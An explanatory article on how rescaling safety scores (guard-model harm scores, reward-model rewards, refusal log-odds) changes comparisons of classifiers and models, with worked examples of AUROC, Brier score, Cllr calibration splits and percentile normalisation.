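# How score normalisation affects comparisons of classifiers and of model safety

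## What are safety scores, and how are they rescaled?

A safety score is a number that rates how harmful a piece of text is, or how a language model responds to harmful requests. Developers use these scores to block dangerous requests, to choose between versions of a model, and to report whether a model has become safer. The tools that produce the scores use different scales. A moderation classifier may return a probability between 0 and 1, while a model trained on human preferences can return any real number.

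Evaluators therefore often rescale scores before they compare or combine them. Any rule for doing this is called score normalisation. Most such rules use the mean, range or percentiles of a set of scores called the reference pool. Readers need to know which pool was used to interpret the rescaled score. For example, an exam mark of 62 may be above average for the class but below average for the country.

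### From a score to a decision

A classifier that looks for harmful text gives each item a score, and a threshold turns the score into a decision. The classifier flags whatever scores above the threshold and passes the rest. Suppose a detector scores 40 messages, 20 of them harmful and 20 benign, and only ever returns four values:

| Score | Harmful messages | Benign messages | Share harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
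| 0.9 | 9 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 0.6 | 6 | 4 | 0.6 |
| 0.3 | 3 | 7 | 0.3 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 8 | 0.2 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the detector flags the top two rows. It catches 15 of the 20 harmful messages, a true-positive rate (TPR) of 0.75, and wrongly flags 5 of the 20 benign ones, a false-positive rate (FPR) of 0.25. At a threshold of 0.6, it flags only the top row, so the TPR falls to 0.45 and the FPR to 0.05. The detector's operating point is the threshold in use, together with the TPR and FPR it gives.

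Operators often choose a threshold by starting from the FPR they can tolerate. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) did this in *Beyond AUROC* for detectors of jailbreaks, prompts written to get round a model's safety training. For an FPR of 5%, they set the threshold at the 95th percentile of the scores of benign prompts. In the table above, that percentile is 0.6, and one benign message in 20 scores above it. The threshold keeps the FPR at 5% only if benign traffic resembles the sample used to set it. For one detector running on Meta's Llama-2, a threshold set for a 5% FPR on curated instructions flagged 23.6% of benign prompts from real users.

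AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a classifier scores a random harmful item above a random benign one, with ties counting half. It doesn't require a threshold. The table contains 20 × 20 = 400 such pairs. The harmful item scores higher in 285 of them and ties in 70, so the AUROC is (285 + 35) / 400 = 0.80. Random scoring would give an expected AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector would score 1. AUROC measures only how items are ranked, and Tehabsim and colleagues found detectors with a high AUROC that still missed most attacks of a particular type at a strict threshold.

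Calibration is how closely scores, read as probabilities, match observed frequencies. In the table, 90% of messages that score 0.9 are harmful, as they should be, but 20% of messages that score 0.1 are harmful too. The usual summary is the expected calibration error, which groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, weighted by group size. For the table, it is 2.5%. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) measured it for nine guard models, which are language models trained to label prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. The lowest average error was 14.4% on prompts and 11.4% on responses, and the models tended to be overconfident.

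Some engineers also call a detector calibrated when its threshold delivers the intended error rates. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) uses the word in this sense and explicitly sets probability calibration aside. The two senses can cause confusion because a detector can stay within its false-positive limit while its scores are useless as probabilities.

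### Four kinds of safety score

Harm detectors score a prompt or a response for harmfulness. Many are guard models, whose scores come from the probabilities behind a one-word verdict. In *TWGuard* (2026), a study of guard models for a particular language community, the score is the probability of "unsafe" if the model's first token is "unsafe", and one minus the probability of "safe" otherwise. Liu and colleagues instead took the model's raw outputs for the label words alone and rescaled them to sum to one. Other designs start from different quantities. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) built a detector that computes the log-likelihood of the text given the label "unsafe" and given the label "safe", then subtracts one from the other. This score has no upper or lower limit, and zero is the natural boundary between safe and unsafe. A logistic function turns the score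 into a probability if safe and unsafe texts are equally common.

A judge is a person or a model that scores another model's outputs, for example for harm. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful requests for which the judge says the model complied. This rate depends heavily on how successes are counted. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examined a study that drew 392 responses per request for one attack and counted a success if the selected response succeeded, but drew only one response per request for a rival attack. A request that works 1% of the time on one try has about a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries.

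Reward models score how good a response is. Developers train them on preferences: in the standard recipe that *RewardBench 2* (2025) follows, each prompt comes with a chosen response and a rejected one, and the model learns to tell them apart. The underlying formula is the Bradley–Terry model,

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)),

where r_A and r_B are the two rewards. Rewards of 2 and 1 give a probability of 0.73, and so do rewards of 102 and 101. Training constrains only the difference, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, so the zero point is arbitrary. For the same reason, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a single reward is not a probability that the response is correct.

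A refusal score is a continuous measure of how inclined a model is to refuse a request. It is usually computed without generating a reply. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) adds up the probabilities of the tokens that typically open a model's refusals, such as the "I" of "I cannot", and takes the log-odds of the sum. *Steering to Say No* (2026) applies the same measure to models that also take images as input, because it detects small shifts in inclination that a count of refusals would miss. The score is still a proxy for actual refusal. The version in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026), the log-probability that the reply opens with "I can't", separates labelled refusals from other replies with an AUROC of only 0.764.

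### Six ways to rescale five numbers

Take five responses that a detector scores 0.20, 0.35, 0.40, 0.50 and 0.80. Their mean is 0.45 and their standard deviation (dividing by five) is 0.20. Six common rules turn them into the following:

| Rule | Formula for a score x | Reference pool | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Min-max scaling | (x − min) / (max − min) | The five scores | 0, 0.25, 0.33, 0.50, 1 |
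| z-score | (x − mean) / standard deviation | The five scores | −1.25, −0.50, −0.25, 0.25, 1.75 |
| Log-odds | ln(x / (1 − x)) | None | −1.39, −0.62, −0.41, 0, 1.39 |
| Ratio to a baseline | x / b | An older model's responses, with mean score b = 0.40 | 0.50, 0.88, 1.00, 1.25, 2.00 |
| Percentile rank | Share of the pool at or below x | The five scores | 20%, 40%, 60%, 80%, 100% |
| Quantile normalisation | The value with the same rank in a target list | The five scores for the ranks; a second detector's scores as the target list (0.01, 0.02, 0.05, 0.60, 0.99) | 0.01, 0.02, 0.05, 0.60, 0.99 |

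Min-max scaling depends on the lowest and highest scores in the set. If the top response scored 1.00 instead of 0.80, a response with a raw score of 0.50 would drop from 0.50 to 0.375 on the new scale, though its raw score had not changed. Fixed bounds avoid this, so adding a model to a ranking doesn't change the other models' scores. Hugging Face's *Scores Normalization* describes how the company's Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open language models, sets the lower bound at the score of random guessing and the upper bound at a perfect score. On a test with four choices per question, a raw score of 0.60 becomes (0.60 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25), or 46.67 on a scale of 0 to 100. Scores below chance become 0.

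A response's z-score is the number of standard deviations its score lies above or below the mean of a group, so it depends on which responses are in the group. The response at 0.50 has a z-score of 0.25 among its four neighbours. In a larger pool with a mean of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.10, the same response has a z-score of 2.

Log-odds can be calculated without a pool. They spread out probabilities near 0 and 1, so going from 0.98 to 0.99 increases the log-odds by 0.70, while going from 0.50 to 0.60 increases them by only 0.41. This suits refusal scores, because many of the probabilities are close to 0 or 1.

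Ratios make sense only where zero means "none". A false positive rate has a true zero, so *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* can sensibly use a ratio to count a detector as damaged by an update to the underlying model if its false positive rate at least doubles or falls by at least half. Rewards have no such zero. A reward of 2 is twice a reward of 1, but adding 100 to both shrinks the ratio to 1.01 without changing anything the reward model predicts.

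Percentile ranks keep the order of the scores but discard the distances between them. Quantile normalisation also ranks the scores, but then replaces each one with the value at the same rank in another list, so both lists end up with the same distribution.

An order-preserving transformation is a rescaling that never changes which of two scores is higher. None of the six rules reverses any pair of scores when applied to one list with one pool. But a rule can reverse pairs when it is applied to two lists, each with its own pool.

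Suppose a second list contains half of each score in the first: 0.10, 0.175, 0.20, 0.25 and 0.40. Its mean is 0.225 and its standard deviation is 0.10. Min-max scaling, z-scores, percentile ranks and quantile normalisation to the same target list each give exactly the same five results for both lists. They therefore remove the level difference between the lists, meaning the difference in how high the scores are overall. Log-odds, or a ratio to one shared baseline, would keep it. Whether the loss matters depends on where the two lists came from.

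### Three comparison situations

**Several instruments score the same items.** Suppose the two lists come from two detectors that scored the same five responses. One list's scores are then half as high as the other's because of a difference between the detectors, which is often only a difference in scale.

Lek and colleagues report results in which this seems to have happened. They compared Google's ShieldGemma 2B with Meta's Llama Guard 4 on BeaverTails, a set of labelled model responses. On a measure of ranking that averages over all thresholds, the two were close, at 86.8 and 89.4 out of 100. Their F1 scores at a fixed threshold of 0.5 were 25.2 and 69.8. F1 combines the share of flagged items that are truly harmful with the share of harmful items caught. ShieldGemma also let through 97.5% of harmless prompts in a separate test of over-blocking. These results suggest that ShieldGemma's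 scores run low and that 0.5 is the wrong threshold for them. A comparison of the two detectors' average scores would therefore mostly reflect their scales rather than the responses.

Rescaling is reasonable here, but it has limits. One detector may score higher than another because its developers gave it a stricter policy, which reflects a real disagreement about what counts as harm. Rescaling also cannot separate responses that a detector gave the same score. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026), a guard that reasons before its verdict put 99.8% of its scores at zero or one.

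**One instrument scores the outputs of several models.** The lists could also be one judge's harm scores for two models' answers to the same five requests. Both lists then use the same unit. The second model's answers score half as high as the first's, which is presumably what the evaluator wanted to find out.

Within-model normalisation, which uses each model's own scores as its reference pool, would erase this result because every model would have a mean z-score of zero, whether its answers were harmful or safe. The evaluator could still find which requests drew the worst answers from a given model, but not which model gave worse answers.

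A level difference is usually the finding here, but not always, because a judge's errors can differ between models. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models each comply with exactly half of the harmful requests and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. The expected ASRs are 0.60 and 0.46, because the judge's mistakes are mostly false alarms on the first model and mostly misses on the second. Such uneven errors are plausible in practice, because Liu and colleagues found that the calibration error of the original Llama Guard was 10.5% on responses from Llama 2 and 49.4% on responses from a model called Solar. An evaluator can't tell from averages how much of a gap comes from the judge's errors, and needs some outputs from each model with trustworthy labels to find out.

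The same kind of score can occur in either situation. For example, two reward models scoring the same responses are several instruments applied to the same items, while one reward model scoring two chatbots' responses is a single instrument applied to several models.

Some safety scores, mainly refusal scores, are calculated from quantities internal to the model being scored. A refusal score uses the model's own token probabilities, so the measure changes with the model. One model may therefore score higher than another because the two differ in how readily they refuse or because the measure differs between them.

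Suppose two models both refuse a request 90% of the time. The first opens every refusal with "I", the second opens half of them with "I" and half with "Sorry", and neither opens any other reply with those words. An evaluator who counts only "I" gets probabilities of 0.90 and 0.45, and log-odds of 2.20 and −0.20. The second model then appears to lean towards compliance, though both refuse equally often. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* reduces this problem by choosing the tokens separately for each model family. It uses the opening tokens of "I'm sorry" and "As an AI" for Alibaba's Qwen chat models, and only that of "I cannot" for Google's Gemma. These sets still may not capture the same share of each model's refusals. In *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, the phrase "I can't" covered about 88% of refusals in the one model it was meant for.

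The format of a question also affects refusal scores. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) gave two models questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, both as open questions and as multiple choice. In multiple choice, the probability of the refusal token stayed near zero, even for questions that the model mostly refused in open form. A low refusal score may therefore be due to how the model words its refusals, the format of the prompt, or a real readiness to comply. Normalising within each model removes the differences in wording, but also removes any real difference in overall readiness to refuse. Letting each model write its full reply and then checking whether it refused is slower but more direct.

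## Which comparisons of classifiers change when scores are rescaled?

Rescaling the scores that several classifiers give the same items can change which classifier looks best. A strictly order-preserving rescaling does not change metrics that depend only on how a classifier ranks the items, but it can greatly change metrics that depend on the values of the scores, even though the classifier itself is the same.

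### Two classifiers with the same ranking

Suppose that classifiers P and Q score the same six messages, and that Q's scores are exactly half of P's:

| Message | P | Q | Either one after min-max scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 0.90 | 0.45 | 1 |
| Harmful | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.86 |
| Harmful | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.71 |
| Benign | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.57 |
| Benign | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| Benign | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0 |

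Both classifiers score every harmful message above every benign one, so both have an AUROC of 1. At a threshold of 0.5, P flags all three harmful messages and one benign message, while Q flags no messages.

P and Q also differ in Brier score, the mean squared difference between the classifier's score and the outcome, where a harmful message counts as 1 and a benign one as 0. Lower is better. P's squared errors are 0.01, 0.04, 0.09, 0.36, 0.09 and 0.04, which average 0.105. Q's average is 0.201. Log loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label. It is 0.36 for P and 0.56 for Q.

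Min-max scaling, with each classifier's own scores as the reference pool, gives P and Q the same six scores, so their results become identical. Both now have a Brier score of 0.075 and a log loss of 0.25, and at a threshold of 0.5 both catch all three positives with one false alarm.

That verdict is right for an operator who can choose the threshold, because 0.325 separates the messages perfectly for Q, as 0.65 does for P. But if an operator installs Q with a built-in threshold of 0.5, it blocks nothing, and this failure does not appear in the rescaled results. Those results match Q's behaviour only if the operator applies the same scaling in use, which is risky because min-max scaling always gives the top score in a batch a 1. In a batch of only the three benign messages, Q's score of 0.30 would become 1, and Q would flag that message.

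Tom Fawcett's tutorial *An introduction to ROC analysis* (2006) warns against comparing different classes of model at a common threshold, because their scores may be on different scales.

### Which metrics survive which rescaling

The table below covers one classifier whose scores all go through the same formula. An affine transformation multiplies every score by a positive number and adds a constant, as min-max scaling and z-scores do. The log-odds transformation, for example, is strictly order-preserving but not affine.

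| Metric | Affine | Any strictly order-preserving | Percentile ranks that create ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | Same | Same | Can change |
| TPR at a fixed FPR | Same | Same | Can change |
| Rank correlation with another list | Same | Same | Can change |
| Ordinary (Pearson) correlation with another list | Same | Can change | Can change |
| Accuracy at a fixed threshold | Can change | Can change | Can change |
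| Brier score | Can change | Can change | Can change |
| Log loss | Can change | Can change | Can change |
| Calibration error | Can change | Can change | Can change |
| Mean score | Can change | Can change | Can change |

The TPR at a fixed FPR stays the same after rescaling because the evaluator recalculates the threshold from the rescaled scores of benign items. If the evaluator kept the old threshold, the TPR could change, as accuracy can.

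Percentile ranks create no new ties when the reference pool is the classifier's own distinct scores, but they can when the pool is a different set of scores. Suppose the pool for P is 0.25, 0.50, 0.75 and 1.00. P's six scores become 75%, 75%, 50%, 50%, 25% and 0%. The third harmful message now ties with the first benign one, so the AUROC drops from 1 to 0.94. If the operator tolerates no false alarms, the TPR drops from 1 to 0.67, because no threshold can separate the tied pair.

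Software that normalises scores doesn't always preserve their order. LM-Polygraph, a toolkit for estimating how uncertain language models are about their outputs, includes a normaliser that sorts scores into bins and replaces each score with the average quality of the outputs in its bin. If outputs in the second most confident bin are better on average than those in the most confident bin, the two bins swap places. The toolkit's documentation mentions this drawback and recommends an alternative that preserves the order. Its min-max normaliser deliberately flips the sign of the scores so that high uncertainty becomes low confidence. An evaluator who overlooked this would see an AUROC of 0.80 become 0.20.

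Some combinations in the table make little sense. A z-score can be negative or greater than 1, so it can't be used to compute log loss. Min-max scaling maps the lowest score to 0 and the highest to 1, so the log loss is infinite if the highest-scoring message is benign.

### Pooling scores after separate rescaling

AUROC can change if an evaluator rescales several lists of scores separately and then pools them. Suppose a harmful-answer detector scores three answers from each of two chatbots. The first chatbot's answers are all harmful and score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, while the second's are all benign and score 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The pooled AUROC is 1. Min-max scaling within each chatbot turns both lists into 1, 0.5 and 0. The harmful answer now scores higher in three of the nine harmful-benign pairs, lower in three and the same in three, so the AUROC falls to 0.5, the value expected from random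 scoring.

Each rescaling kept the order of scores within its own list. But every pair here contains one answer from each chatbot, so its two scores were rescaled by different formulas. When an evaluation pools many models, most pairs are of this kind. If ten models each contribute the same number of harmful answers and the same number of benign ones, 90% of the pairs of a harmful and a benign answer involve two different models.

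Pooling after separate rescaling can also raise the AUROC. If an evaluator pools the raw scores of P and Q, the AUROC is 33/36, or 0.92, because P's score of 0.60 for a benign message is higher than all three of Q's scores for harmful ones. After separate min-max scaling, it is 1. The raw figure is misleading here because P and Q are different classifiers whose scores were never on a common scale. For the two chatbots, the raw figure was right because one detector scored both. The evaluator can avoid the problem with P and Q by computing a separate AUROC for each. That isn't possible for the chatbots, because neither gave both harmful and benign answers.

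### A metric implies a way of setting thresholds

Choosing between a metric that depends on score values and one that depends only on their order means making an assumption about how the operator will set the threshold, as Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2012) showed in *A Unified View of Performance Metrics*.

Operators differ in how much weight they give to false alarms and misses. Let k be the weight of a false alarm divided by the combined weight of a false alarm and a miss. If a miss counts nine times as much as a false alarm, k is 0.1. An evaluator who doesn't know k can average the classifier's losses over all values of k from 0 to 1, treating them as equally likely. The average still depends on the rule used to choose a threshold for each k.

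One rule is to set the threshold equal to k. An operator who considers misses nine times as costly flags everything above 0.1. If the classifier is perfectly calibrated, no other threshold is cheaper. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues proved that the average loss under this rule is the Brier score. To see why, scale the two costs so that they add up to 2, which makes a false alarm cost 2k and a miss 2(1 − k). The classifier misses a harmful item with score s whenever k is at least s, and the average cost of this is

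∫ₛ¹ 2(1 − k) dk = (1 − s)².

It flags a benign item with score s whenever k is below s, at an average cost of

∫₀ˢ 2k dk = s².

P scores the first harmful message 0.90 and misses it only when k is 0.90 or more, with an average loss of 0.01. Q scores it 0.45 and misses it whenever k is 0.45 or more, with an average loss of 0.30. These losses are the squared errors that make up the Brier score.

Another rule takes no account of the score values and flags a chosen share of items, starting from the top. In the paper's version, this share is 1 − k, so an operator with a k of 0.1 flags 90% of items. The average loss is then

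h(1 − h)(1 − 2 × AUROC) + 1/3,

where h is the share of items that are harmful. Only the AUROC depends on the classifier, so P and Q do equally well.

The paper compares two real models, a naive Bayes classifier (a simple probabilistic method) and a decision tree. Lower losses are better:

| How the operator sets the threshold | Matching metric | Loss, naive Bayes | Loss, decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|
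| Always 0.5 | Error rate | 0.510 | 0.375 |
| Equal to the cost share | Brier score | 0.328 | 0.231 |
| To flag a share of items that depends on the costs | AUROC | 0.188 | 0.248 |
| At the best possible value for each cost | Refinement loss | 0.095 | 0.209 |

Naive Bayes ranked the items better, with an AUROC of 0.791 against 0.671 for the decision tree. But its scores ran from about 0.48 to 0.78, so a threshold of 0.5 put almost everything in the same class. The decision tree therefore does better when the operator takes the scores at face value, even though naive Bayes does better when only their order is used. The last row gives the loss that remains with perfect thresholds. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues call it an optimistic limit, because the best threshold on one set of data may not be the best on the next.

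Rescaling can move a classifier from one row of this table to another. Percentile ranks spread scores evenly between 0 and 1, so the first two rules that depend on k pick the same thresholds. On a large dataset, the Brier score then equals the formula with AUROC above. The naive Bayes model's Brier score would fall from 0.328 to about 0.188, which is better than the tree's 0.231. An operator benefits from this gain only if they also convert scores to percentile ranks in use. For anyone else, the new Brier score just restates the AUROC, so reporting both adds no information.

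Most published evaluations don't average over thresholds in this way. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) reviewed papers from three machine learning conferences and found that most used either a fixed threshold or a measure of the top-ranked items. It argues for the Brier score and log loss, which cover a range of thresholds, and derives a version of the Brier score that covers only the thresholds an operator might plausibly use.

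That restriction can matter a lot for safety, where misses often do much more harm than false alarms. P has the better Brier score overall. At a threshold of 0.1, however, P flags all six messages, including the three benign ones, while Q catches the same three harmful messages with two false alarms. Averaged over thresholds from 0.05 to 0.2, Q has the lower loss. Q's scores are too low for harmful messages but closer to the truth than P's for benign ones, and at low thresholds only the benign messages cause errors.

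### Is AUROC a fair way to compare classifiers?

In *Measuring classifier performance*, the statistician David Hand (2009) called AUROC incoherent. An operator who knows the costs of both errors can pick the threshold with the lowest total cost. If the costs are unknown, an evaluator can average this lowest cost over a range of cost ratios, giving more weight to the likelier ones. Hand showed that AUROC is equivalent to such an average, but with weights that come from the classifier's own scores. Each score is the best threshold for some cost ratio, and the cost ratios that correspond to common scores get more weight. The weights therefore differ between classifiers with different score distributions.

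In one of Hand's constructed examples, two classifiers both have an AUROC of 0.75, but the calculation puts a weight of about 0.7 on the two errors being equally serious for one classifier and no weight on it for the other. Yet missing a harmful message is just as bad whichever classifier misses it. Hand compares this to measuring one person's height in inches and another's in centimetres, then saying that the person with the bigger number is taller.

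Hand's alternative, the H measure, uses the same weights for every classifier. By default, they are highest for equal misclassification costs and fall to zero at the extremes, though Hand suggests lopsided weights where one error is clearly worse. AUROC and H can rank models differently. On a small set of bank customers, one model had an AUROC of 0.567 and an H of 0.038, while another had a higher AUROC of 0.591 but a lower H of 0.035. Both models were barely better than chance and the gaps are tiny, so the example shows only that the order can change.

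Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011), in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, replied that the problem comes from assuming that operators always choose the best threshold. Operators may not know how to find it, and a threshold that was best on validation data may do poorly on new data, as when the jailbreak detector exceeded its false-positive limit on real users' prompts.

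They proposed picking an item at random and using its score as the threshold, with all costs equally likely. If harmful and benign items carry equal weight, the expected loss is

(1 − AUROC)/2 + 1/4.

Neither the choice of item nor the distribution of costs depends on the classifier, so Hand's objection no longer applies. The 1/4 is the loss from choosing thresholds at random, which occurs even with a perfect ranking. According to the paper, H is a close variant of the older area under the cost curve, and H's default weights are at least as arbitrary as uniform ones.

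This makes AUROC consistent, but hardly anyone sets thresholds by picking a random item. Flagging a chosen share of items is more realistic, and the two sides largely agree about that rule. Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2013), in *When is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve ...*, still hold that AUROC is incoherent when the operator flags everything above some probability, and they show this without referring to costs. But they accept that it is coherent for screening, where limited resources fix the share of cases that people can investigate. Different classifiers then need different thresholds to flag the same share, which is not irrational.

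Their remaining objection is that AUROC treats every share as equally likely, an assumption they call "seldom if ever appropriate". This objection seems right for moderation. A team that can review 1% of messages doesn't need an average that gives flagging 60% of them as much weight as flagging 1%. The TPR at a low FPR, or the share of harmful messages in the top 1%, would be more useful to the team, and strictly order-preserving rescaling leaves both unchanged, as it does AUROC.

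The dispute is about how to weight different thresholds or costs, and settling it wouldn't help distinguish P from Q. H, like AUROC, depends only on how a classifier orders the items, so P and Q get perfect scores on both measures.

### Reporting discrimination and calibration separately

P and Q have different Brier scores, but we can't tell from those scores whether Q's problem is poor ranking or a poor scale. Brümmer and du Preez (2006) proposed a measure that can separate the two problems, the log-likelihood-ratio cost (Cllr), for speaker recognition, where software judges whether two recordings are of the same person. They designed it for detectors that return a likelihood ratio and leave the decision to the user.

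A likelihood ratio (LR) is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if the item is harmful than if it is benign. The detector that Lek, Mălan and colleagues built returns the logarithm of such a ratio. One advantage of the ratio is that it doesn't depend on how common harmful items are, as *The PAV algorithm optimizes binary proper scoring rules* (2013) explains. The user accounts for that afterwards with Bayes' rule. An LR of 9 means a 90% chance of harm if half of all items are harmful, but about 0.9% if one in a thousand is.

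The formula is

Cllr = ½ × [average of log₂(1 + 1/LR) over harmful items + average of log₂(1 + LR) over benign items].

A detector that always returns an LR of 1, and so provides no information, has a Cllr of 1. A lower Cllr is better, and a badly calibrated detector can score above 1.

To split the total, an evaluator finds the lowest Cllr that rescaling the scores can achieve without reversing their order. The pool adjacent violators (PAV) algorithm finds this rescaling. It sorts the items by score, groups those with equal scores, and calculates the share of harmful items in each group. Wherever a group has a lower share than the next lower-scoring group, the algorithm merges the two and recalculates the share, repeating this until the shares never fall as the scores rise. With equal numbers of harmful and benign items, a share p corresponds to an LR of p/(1 − p).

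The Cllr after this step is the discrimination loss, which comes from the ranking. The rest of the original Cllr is the calibration loss, which comes from the scale. The table below gives both losses for P, Q and the 40-message detector from the previous section, which returned only the scores 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Each score s is treated as an LR of s/(1 − s).

| Detector | Cllr | Discrimination loss | Calibration loss |
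|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.52 | 0 | 0.52 |
| Q | 0.81 | 0 | 0.81 |
| P or Q after min-max scaling | 0.36 | 0 | 0.36 |
| 40-message detector | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.02 |

Q and the 40-message detector have similar totals for opposite reasons. Q ranks perfectly but on a bad scale, so a better conversion of its scores would remove the whole loss. The 40-message detector's scores are already nearly right, and PAV changes only the score of 0.1, which becomes 0.2. But the detector often fails to separate harmful messages from benign ones, and no order-preserving rescaling will fix that. The third row also shows that min-max scaling isn't a form of calibration, since it makes P and Q identical but leaves a calibration loss of 0.36.

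An evaluator who recalibrated every detector before comparing them would report only the discrimination column. That column suits a developer who has labelled data and plans to recalibrate anyway, but for someone who will use the detector as it comes, it omits all of Q's loss. The calibration column is not enough by itself either. A detector that always returned an LR of 1 would be useless but have no calibration loss, as *The distribution of calibrated likelihood functions on the probability-likelihood Aitchison simplex* (2025) points out.

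In real systems, too, one loss can change without the other. In *A discriminative condition-aware backend for speaker verification* (2019), the random training seed had a significant effect on the model's calibration but not on its discrimination. Two such runs would have similar AUROCs but different error rates at the same threshold. Other fields also report the two losses separately. *The VoicePrivacy 2020 Challenge Evaluation Plan* (2022), for a competition on disguising speakers' identities, does so alongside the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where misses and false alarms are equally frequent. *Forensic Activity Classification Using Digital Traces from iPhones* (2025) does so for evidence about what a phone's owner was doing.

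The split is only an estimate. PAV is fitted to the same data it is tested on, and *A Speaker Verification Backend with Robust Performance across Conditions* (2021) warns that the discrimination loss can be too low on small samples. The zeros for P and Q are an extreme case, since six messages can't show that a detector never makes ranking errors. *A Decision-Theoretic Framework for Comparing Likelihood Ratio Methods* (2026) describes the opposite bias, in which too much of the loss is counted as discrimination. With only a few dozen labelled items, an evaluator shouldn't read much into a small difference in either column.

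Calibration may not carry over to new data either. *A discriminative condition-aware backend for speaker verification* compared several calibration sets and found that none was best for all its test sets. A detector recalibrated on one kind of traffic can therefore show a calibration loss again on another.

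## What does percentile normalisation remove?

Converting each model's harm scores to percentile ranks among that model's own scores keeps the order of its outputs but removes all differences between models in the level, spread and extremes of their scores. A very harmful model and a nearly harmless one therefore get the same average. Ranking both models against a shared reference pool restores some of these differences but can still hide how severe the worst outputs are.

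### Why every model gets the same distribution

Let X be the harm score of a random output from a model, and let F be the cumulative distribution function of the model's scores, so F(x) is the probability that X is at or below x. The output's percentile rank is U = F(X), the probability that another random output from the same model scores no higher.

Assume that the scores are continuous, so that two outputs never tie. For any u between 0 and 1, let x_u be the highest score for which F(x_u) = u. An output has a rank of at most u exactly when its score is at most x_u, so

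P(U ≤ u) = P(X ≤ x_u) = F(x_u) = u.

If a model's scores have a continuous distribution F, their percentile ranks within F are uniformly distributed on 0 to 1, whatever F is. Every model's ranks therefore have mean ∫₀¹ u du = 1/2 and variance ∫₀¹ u² du − (1/2)² = 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12. This holds for any continuous score, including the rewards that *InfAlign* (2024) converts to percentiles under a base model.

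Suppose one model's harm scores are spread evenly from 0 to 0.2 and another's from 0.6 to 1. If each model's outputs are ranked separately, an output that scores 0.1 from the first model and one that scores 0.8 from the second both get a percentile rank of 0.5. The first model's most harmful output gets a rank of 1 and the second model's least harmful output gets a rank of 0, even though the second model's output has a raw score three times as high.

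A rule that flags the top 5% of each model's outputs therefore cannot show which model is more harmful. The probability that U is above 0.95 is 0.05 for every model, so the rule flags about 50 of every 1,000 outputs. If a developer halves the harm score of every output, the rule still flags the same outputs. Tehabsim and colleagues instead set their threshold at the 95th percentile of benign prompts. This threshold stays fixed when the traffic changes, so the share it flags can rise or fall.

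### What survives, and what ties do

Percentile normalisation, like any order-preserving rescaling, preserves whatever depends only on the order of one model's outputs. This includes the model's AUROC and the rank correlation between its harm scores and another variable, such as conversation length. If the model's answers get more harmful as conversations get longer, their percentile ranks will rise too.

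Ties complicate percentile normalisation because there are several ways to rank tied scores. Rousseau (2011), in *Percentile rank scores are congruous indicators of relative performance, or aren't they?*, gives an example of 13 citation counts in which three papers have 15 citations each and four have fewer. Counting the scores at or below 15 gives the three papers a rank of 7/13, or 54%, while counting only the scores below 15 gives 4/13, or 31%.

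The choice matters most when a judge gives only two scores. Suppose a judge scores each answer 0 for harmless or 1 for harmful, and that 10% of one model's answers are harmful. Its harmless answers get a rank of 0.9 under the "at or below" rule, its harmful ones get 1, and the mean is 0.91. A model with 90% harmful answers also gets 0.91, since 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.91. If half of a model's answers are harmful, its mean is only 0.75, so it appears safer than the model with 10%. The mean under this rule is

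1/2 + (sum of the squared shares of each score) / 2,

so it measures how concentrated the scores are. A model that never gives a harmful answer gets a rank of 1 for every output, and a rule that flags ranks above 0.95 would flag all of them.

The usual remedy is the mid-rank, which is the share of scores below a given score plus half the share equal to it. *Quantile Based Variable Mining* (2011) credits the underlying function to the statistician Emanuel Parzen. *Minimally Discrete and Minimally Randomized p-Values* (2026) proves that mid-ranks have a mean of exactly 1/2, with or without ties. If F rises from a to b at a tied score, a share b − a of the outputs have the mid-rank (a + b)/2, so they contribute (b² − a²)/2 to the mean. When these contributions are added from the lowest score to the highest, the intermediate terms cancel and leave 1/2.

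All three two-score models above then get a mean of 0.50. This removes the misleading ranking but also confirms that we can't use within-model ranks to tell which model is more harmful.

### One example, three reference pools

Suppose one judge scores five answers from each of two models for harm. The first row below shows the scores, and the other rows show their percentile ranks, meaning the share of the pool at or below each score.

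| Reference pool | Model A | Model B | Mean, A | Mean, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (raw scores) | 0.02, 0.04, 0.06, 0.10, 0.30 | 0.12, 0.24, 0.36, 0.60, 0.95 | 0.104 | 0.454 |
| Each model's own scores | 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1.0 | 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1.0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| All ten scores | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.7 | 0.5, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0 | 0.34 | 0.76 |
| A's scores only | 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1.0 | 0.8, 0.8, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 | 0.60 | 0.92 |

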